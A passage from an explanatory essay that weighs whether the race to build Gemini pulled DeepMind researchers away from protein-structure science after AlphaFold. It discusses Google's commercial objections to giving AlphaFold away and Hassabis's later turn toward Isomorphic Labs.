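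Moult also noted that many proteins work as parts of larger molecular machines or switch between several shapes, and that researchers still struggle to predict those changes or how molecules will bind to the proteins. A laboratory devoted to science might have kept the same team together to work on these problems. Scientific American also mentions reports of friction inside Google over Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Google's managers could have raised this commercial objection without any competitor, but competition made it more persuasive because every researcher who stayed on proteins was one fewer to work on Gemini.

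Hassabis has not given up on the original plan. Nolan reported that when Hassabis stepped back from daily management in August 2026, he told staff he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs. General models have also become useful for science, as Pachocki's remark about mathematics suggests, so a researcher who moves from AlphaFold to Gemini has not necessarily left science. If science lost anything to the rivalry, it was most likely another project like AlphaFold that DeepMind would have started after 2022 if it had not needed the people for Gemini, though there is no direct evidence that it had one in mind.
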